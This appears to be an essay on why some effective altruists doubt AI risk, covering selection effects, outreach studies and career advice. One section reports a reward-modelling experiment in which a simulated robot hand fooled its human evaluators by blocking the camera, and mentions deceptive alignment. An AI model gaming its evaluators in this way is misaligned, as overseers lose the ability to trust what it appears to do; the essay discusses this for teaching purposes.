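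A few months later, *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reported interviews with 22 members of EA who thought either that general AI could not plausibly cause human extinction or that the movement overrated AI safety. Trötzmüller believed in the risk himself and wanted to understand why others didn't. He recruited interviewees by asking on Reddit, Slack and Facebook for people who thought the concerns were overblown. He wanted to collect a wide variety of arguments and calls the sample biased in many ways, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common any of the arguments is.

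The interviewees talked a lot about social pressure, but mostly about its effect on believers. One thought the AI safety community looked like a cult around Yudkowsky. Another thought that working on AI risk brought prestige, and that people who had spent years on the problem would not want to admit it was less serious than they had thought. At least one worried that belief in AI risk came from a few respected thinkers, since people outside EA did not seem to arrive at it by themselves. The remark closest to Hyvärinen's experience was that EA made people feel they weren't contributing unless they worked on AI.

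Trötzmüller did not ask whether people felt free to disagree, so his interviews don't show whether others hid their doubts as she did. Some doubters did speak up, though. One interviewee described years of "soft questioning and pushback" within the community, and complained that researchers had not responded by making a clear public case for their projects. Forum readers also liked the post, giving it a score of 293, although it helped that its author was on their side.

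In September 2022 another ML practitioner, who had worked on language models at university and at a language technology company, described leaving a local EA group. They had been a member since friends founded it, but had stopped attending, largely because of their friends' belief in AI risk, which reminded them of a cult. When they voiced disbelief, people often asked them to prove it, and then said it was only a matter of time before someone developed the dangerous technology. They linked to Hyvärinen's essay as an excellent description of similar feelings, though unlike her they seem to have had little trouble saying what they thought. A former sceptic replied, pointing to respected AI researchers who shared the concern, agreeing that some scepticism was healthy and offering to talk.

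Later complaints are angrier. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, describes a movement that has abandoned the rigour of its charity research for belief in imminent AGI. It predicts that nobody will listen until the bubble bursts, but people did. One commenter agreed that EA expected AGI too soon and would lose some credibility, but thought the evidence far too weak for the post's confidence, and argued that even a 10% chance would justify the work. Another found the post too strongly worded but argued at length that EA might be overspending on AI. The post has aged badly, because it treats AGI as far off and AI as having little practical use, which is hard to reconcile with the progress METR has measured since.

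*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, from January 2026, was received more harshly at first. It criticises forecasts of early AGI for relying on stories and improvised models. The first reply called one of its paragraphs a narrative argument itself and announced a downvote. Another commenter, who had also criticised overconfident forecasts, then debated with the author at length and quite civilly over what should count as evidence. But the author later complained that the hostile reply was the most upvoted comment, even though the post contained no story, and that the atmosphere strongly discouraged them from taking part. They also objected when moderators limited how often another dissenting user could post, while granting that this user had at times been quite confrontational.

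The same person may well have written the September 2022 and January 2026 posts, so they shouldn't count as two independent accounts. The complaints also differ from Hyvärinen's, because these writers said what they thought and disliked the response, whereas she had trouble saying what she thought. An online forum is a bad place to look for people like her, because people who keep their doubts to themselves don't post about them.

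### What agreement inside EA is worth

Silence and departures also affect how much an undecided person can learn from widespread agreement in EA. A friend of Hyvärinen's outside EA, an algorithms researcher, asked her for reading and finished her whole list of EA books. He found *Superintelligence* a bit nuts and Russell obviously sane, and thought he might do more with EA at some point, but the AI part was too weird and he was going to stay out of it. Hyvärinen herself writes that she might have hastily decided the movement wasn't for her if she had known in 2019 how many leading figures in EA took AI risk seriously.

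Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people look into AI risk and 30 are convinced. If 80% of the convinced and 10% of the unconvinced then stay in the movement, 24 believers and 7 doubters remain. A newcomer would find that 77% of the people around her are convinced, although only 30% of those who looked into the question were. If 60 of the 100 had been convinced, she would find 92% agreement. The agreement is still some evidence, but much weaker than it seems, because this selection effect can produce a large majority whether the case is persuasive or fairly unpersuasive.

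Doubters who stay but keep quiet further distort the impression of what people in EA believe. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many members of EA, including some who work in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill us all, and that people judge the movement by its loudest minority. This fits what Hyvärinen's friends told her about fuzzy opinions, and more people may have shared her uncertainty than she thought.

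Caleb raised a selection problem under her essay. If intuition plays a large part in persuading people, those who lack it and can't say exactly why they disagree will have little to defend themselves with, even if they are right. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has extended this point from people to the arguments themselves. A small, clever community has spent years developing the case for AI risk, but no community has spent as long on the case against, because people who think the idea is nonsense go and do something else. The best sceptical arguments may therefore never get written, and believers will win most of their debates whether or not they are right.

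Sempere and his forecasting colleagues compare this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics. They concede that the same imbalance exists between biologists and creationists, so it doesn't show that the better-prepared side is wrong. Sempere put the chance of doom at around 10% and was arguing against people who put it at 80% or more.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the effect is real but small. He argued that people in EA look for flaws in their own arguments much more than apologists do. Both sides have also had time to put a lot of work into the debate, and an imbalance of effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Anyone can examine the arguments directly instead of wondering what the missing critics would have said. He also thought social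 pressure outside EA was stronger and pushed people the other way. The idea of AI overthrowing humanity had sounded very weird to him too, and he had needed time and people to discuss it with before he could weigh it properly.

Examining the arguments is good advice in general, but it doesn't help Hyvärinen much because she had already done so. Many of the people around her had found the arguments convincing straight away or had always thought AI would matter. If a shared intuition persuaded them, she needs to know how common that intuition is among people who never joined effective altruism, and she can't see that because of the selection effect.

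Bensinger's point about outside pressure is stronger, and Hyvärinen's own story supports it. She learned about AI in a department where nobody seemed worried about doomsday, and she expected friends outside EA to ridicule her if she changed her mind. A student in that department who found AI risk plausible would also have had reasons to keep quiet. So if Hyvärinen discounts her EA friends' agreement because doubters may have left or kept quiet, she has to discount her professors' agreement as well.

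## What her account suggests for outreach and career advice

Hyvärinen could not learn much from the fact that people on each side agreed with one another, so she had to find out why particular people believed what they did. Most of her proposals in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* follow from that. She wrote them mainly as notes to herself, but she hoped the essay would help people who run groups and need to know how others react to arguments about AI safety. Commenters drew broader lessons, some of which go well beyond her own case.

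### Asking what convinced people

For a long time, Hyvärinen and her friends sent each other links when they disagreed. A friend would send a text meant to explain the point better, and after reading it she would be just as confused and sometimes less convinced. Her friends seemed equally puzzled that texts that meant so much to them didn't get the point across. She writes that it took her "way too long" to ask what they had read before they were convinced. When she did, she learned that most of them had been interested before they read anything.

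She also wondered whether practical experience with AI made people harder to convince. She used the AGISF chat to look for participants who had worked with ML before they came to AI safety, and wrote to five people. One didn't answer, and she left out another because she believed that person had come to AI safety first. The remaining three were the ones who named *Superintelligence*. The person she left out later commented that they had studied a little AI beforehand, and that they liked the book too.

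She can infer very little from three answers about how ML people in general react to the book. Even if only half of such people would have named it, three in a row would do so one time in eight. A bigger problem is that she asked people on an AI safety course, which someone with an ML background who read *Superintelligence* and thought it was nonsense had little reason to join. So she learned what had influenced people who were already interested, but not how many readers the book had put off. She concluded only that *Superintelligence* might be a good first recommendation after all.

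Her question can be more useful to an organiser than the answers. If people near her accepted the arguments because they already expected AI to matter, sending the same reading to someone without that expectation may do nothing. It makes sense to ask what a person already thinks before choosing a book for them. How a group hands over the book can matter too. In a forum comment, Hyvärinen wrote that Finnish student organisations rarely give things away except as advertising, so she would be suspicious of a free book and probably wouldn't read it. EA Finland lent books or sold them for a token sum instead.

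### Her complaints about conversation

One commenter, who had taken about three years to understand the argument, apologised for being another frustrating person with a link and sent Hyvärinen a post they had written. She replied that links bothered her less when the sender was also the author, but that she had now read the post and didn't know whether to criticise particular passages or describe how it had affected her. It had mostly left her unmoved. The commenter asked her to say what was wrong with it, which would have been a good question to send with the link.

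As Hyvärinen learned the field's terms, she also noticed that other people explained them quite differently from how she understood them. When she asked for clarification, they sometimes realised they weren't sure either. The confusing discussion at her career club was about mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. The commenter rachelAF also found them incredibly difficult to reason about, and Ngo planned to drop the term from his follow-up course material.

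Another commenter said that they mentally translate "EA AI safety language" into normal language. In their version, training an AI means searching through possible programs for one that gives good outputs. It is easy to check whether a program has labelled a picture of an animal correctly, but much harder to check whether a drug it has designed treats the disease, and people will want AI for problems like drug design. This explains a good part of the alignment problem without saying that the AI wants or plans anything. The commenter remained fairly sceptical, putting the existential risk from AI over the next century at about 10%.

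Hyvärinen's main remedy is a conversation in which someone convinced of AI safety puts expert opinion aside and explains what they themselves currently believe. She might then manage to do the same. She also wanted this person to know about her "AI safety compatible" mode, so that they could help her notice when she slipped into it.

She suggested that groups adopt her mathematics professor's rule that "I did not understand anything" is a valid question. Another of her lecturers told students that if they finished an exercise without using all the assumptions, they had made either a mistake or an important discovery. The lecturer surely expected a mistake nearly every time, but allowed for a discovery. Hyvärinen wanted beginners in EA to be treated the same way, and admitted that this was difficult. Some adults don't believe her when she says she values their opinion.

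These remedies are hard for the other person in the conversation. Someone who hears "I did not understand anything" has to start again, and someone who stops relying on expert opinion may find they have few reasons of their own. Smaller courtesies take almost no effort. When a forum post recommended the writings of "Eliezer, Paul, Nate, and John", Hyvärinen pointed out that newcomers wouldn't know who these people were, and the authors added full names and links.

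### The word "deceive"

Her objection to the AGISF curriculum shows what a group can gain by listening to a doubter. The passage she disliked compared several ways of training AI systems, including reward modelling, in which people judge samples of an agent's behaviour, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns to score well with that program. The weakness of this method is that it rewards the agent for anything people approve of, even when they have misjudged it. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and others, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

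The curriculum cited that paper as an example of an agent learning to deceive the human evaluator. It added a 2020 example in which an agent learned to "deceive" its reward model, this time putting the verb in quotation marks. Hyvärinen blamed the evaluators' labelling and acknowledged that her objection was partly a matter of taste. But the field calls deliberate deception "deceptive alignment", and the similar wording makes it hard for a newcomer to tell the two apart.

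Ngo thanked her and posted the old and new versions side by side. In the new version, the first agent learns "behaviour which misled the human evaluator", and the second learns behaviour that its reward model misclassified. The new version also adds a caveat about deliberate deception and keeps the warning that reward modelling can reward manipulative or deceptive actions.

Ngo dropped the word but kept the concern, and I think that was right. Hyvärinen's description omits how training can reinforce an evaluator's errors. If a person mislabels photographs at random, the training data just gets noisier. In reward modelling, the agent keeps practising and training strengthens whatever happens to fool the evaluator, so the errors no longer cancel out. This is dangerous even if the agent intends nothing. The new version conveys this better than the old one or her objection.

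Better wording doesn't settle how worried to be about AI risk, though. The forum post *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* also attributes its author's former belief to misleading language, along with motivated reasoning and anchoring on unjustified probabilities. Yet it suggests, based on what the author called a very rough draft, that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰, which nobody could know with that much confidence.

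### What persuades machine learning researchers

Hyvärinen thought many data scientists would be willing to hear about practical, well-explained ways to make AI systems safer. She liked Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" but would have been reluctant to discuss it with colleagues at her day job. She wanted something closer to current technology.

A small pilot study supports her on this. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory AI safety materials to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three major ML conferences, and published the results in December 2022. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical material by ML researchers for ML researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts "More is Different for AI" came first, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on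 power-seeking AI came last. An essay by Cotra also did badly, although people in EA tend to like both it and Carlsmith's talk. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

A commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts may have ranked first because they spend little time on AI risk and so say less that anyone would dispute. By that reasoning, an article that didn't mention AI risk at all could have won. The least popular items were among the most direct about existential risk. Gates's own talk came second, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact ranking. An organiser could use the study to choose texts that ML researchers are likely to enjoy, but those texts might not make readers any more worried about AI risk.

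Field found no clear effect in his reading experiment, which was a more direct test of persuasion. He randomly assigned his AI experts one of four short readings: a piece by Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that avoided existential risk and served as the baseline. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Russell's piece was the favourite, as his book was with Hyvärinen, but even texts as different as Aschenbrenner's and the WIRED article got similar responses. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. One respondent objected that a reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

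Field concludes from the link between unfamiliarity and scepticism that communication should begin with clear concepts. Clear concepts weren't enough for Hyvärinen, but a distinction Field takes from Steinhardt describes her well. An engineering approach to AI safety starts from problems in existing systems, while a philosophical approach involves thinking about very advanced systems without knowing many details. Hyvärinen could follow Bostrom's scenarios and she knew her daily work, but she found it really difficult to think somewhere in between. Neither engineering nor philosophical texts help much if the connection between them is missing.

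In Field's survey, 43% of the experts thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Outreach could start from this overlap, since someone who holds both views might be glad to work on making systems safer without ever accepting the estimates common in EA.

Conversation seems to have more effect than reading. In early 2022, before the pilot study, Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from submissions to two of the same conferences. The interviews asked when they expected AGI and what they made of the main arguments for AI risk. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen,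 nine also gave an estimate of when it might. This was also Hyvärinen's main disagreement with Barten, and she too softened her position when he questioned her. Gates's team suspected that long, one-on-one conversations partly explained the results, and thought that a fellow researcher with a strong technical background might be the best person to hold them.

Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to get experienced ML professionals involved in AI safety, later did something similar on a larger scale. It held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Only 52% gave feedback, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement, so about 41% of everyone called reported that it helped. Arkose collected this feedback immediately after the call, when people are likely to be most enthusiastic.

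This is encouraging for Hyvärinen's remedy, but neither project had a comparison group. People who agree to talk to a stranger about AI safety are probably more open to it than those who ignore the email, and "a lasting effect" could be small. The interviewees also got to explain their own views at length, which is what Hyvärinen felt she was missing. Nobody has separated the effect of being heard from the effect of the arguments.

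### Who career advice is for

Hyvärinen's experience with 80,000 Hours shows how badly general career advice can misfire. The website featured some exceptional people, and some of its advice aimed to get "10–20 people" worldwide into a particular field. She concluded that it was trying to change perhaps 500 careers, and that hers clearly wasn't among the 500 most important in the world. She then took an episode of its podcast as confirmation that working in AI safety required an ML doctorate from a specific group at a specific top university, which left her a bit sad but also relieved. A computer science student in her group heard the same part of the episode and concluded that you don't even need a doctorate if you are motivated.

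Hyvärinen's explanation is that people hear what they want to hear. She had been looking for proof that she wasn't a good fit, so clearer wording might not have helped her much. The commenter who had studied psychology blamed the advice more than she did. They thought telling people they need a doctorate from a top-ten university unintentionally gives everyone else permission not to care about the problem. They considered this one of the most likely ways for 80,000 Hours to do harm. They had noticed a recent shift towards saying the field also needs people in operations and governance, which they thought was better but open to the same objection.

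The commenter is right that advice about who should work on a problem can affect who thinks about it at all. Most people will never work on AI safety, but they may vote on it, donate to it or, like Hyvärinen, influence what a local group believes. Career advisers could say more plainly that being unsuited to a job is no reason to ignore the problem. But hiding how competitive the jobs are to keep people interested would be a mistake.

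Hyvärinen later set up a career advising service at EA Finland, starting in May 2022, with funding that let her spend one day a week on it and other projects. In her post about the service, she recommends that other local groups consider offering one to complement 80,000 Hours. Some members didn't feel impressive enough to apply to 80,000 Hours, and a local adviser could talk to them in Finnish and encourage them to apply anyway. Other local groups also do a good deal of this work. *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping* lists about 150 advisees a year at the group in Washington, DC, which puts them in touch with practitioners in each field.

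When giving career advice, she mostly listens. She treats the person seeking advice as the expert on their own situation, asks about the typical options in their field, and looks for uncertainties that they can reduce. One advisee wondered whether they could afford to do a doctorate, so they looked up the usual salary together and calculated that it was enough. Volunteers train for a day by taking turns of five to ten minutes advising a real person, ideally someone who knows only a little about EA, while the others watch. She advises against starting an advice service if nobody in the group can give compassionate, informed advice, or if volunteers can't answer requests within a reasonable time.

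Hyvärinen thought advisers should not try to persuade people to adopt EA's priorities. The chance of changing someone's values in a single call is small, and she thought it much more valuable to have a service where people could safely bring their own values. Some of her colleagues felt that advisers should sometimes try, since more people would then work on the most effective causes.

AI safety was one of the subjects Hyvärinen found hardest to advise on. Typically, the person had just finished an introductory course, had heard that AI safety was important and wanted to explore it. She wanted to be open about her own significant uncertainty and also to encourage the person to read and make up their own mind. But saying both could confuse people, and she worried about putting them off or seeming dishonest. She never found a neat solution. She tells advisees that there are no secret EA truths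 and that they are getting one normal person's understanding.

Hyvärinen is cautious in judging how well the service works. People gave almost no negative feedback, and some called it the best career advice they had ever had, but she suspects most people benefit from spending an hour thinking about their career with somebody, almost regardless of the quality of the advice. The same could be true of Arkose's calls.

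### Whether doubters are worth the time

All this takes hours per person, and people doing outreach have little time. Hyvärinen's friends accepted the arguments quickly, but she was still undecided after years of reading and discussion. An organiser who wants more people working on AI safety could reasonably look for more people like her friends. In Gates's interviews, only 13 of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested, even though the interviewer had tended not to ask the most sceptical ones.

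Arkose made this choice when it invited only the conference authors it considered most likely to benefit. It still had to close for lack of money, although it had earlier reported that several funders considered it close to their bar for funding. The funders gave little or no explanation. One of Arkose's guesses was that they feared clumsy outreach would make senior researchers less interested. Hyvärinen accepts a version of this argument, since EA Finland was wary of advertising its career advice very broadly to people whose idea of doing good was far from its own.

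One commenter worried that if EA selects people who intuitively agree with certain answers, its members will be less able to notice one another's biases. That is a good reason to keep some doubters around, but organisers don't have to spend years trying to convince each of them. Listening to their objections takes much less time. Without first convincing Hyvärinen of anything, Ngo needed only a few minutes with her complaint about "deceive" to improve a text for a course with hundreds of participants.

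When Hyvärinen described EA Finland's advising service, it had 13 volunteer advisers and could advise more people than were asking. A group with spare capacity has time to spend an hour with someone who may never agree.
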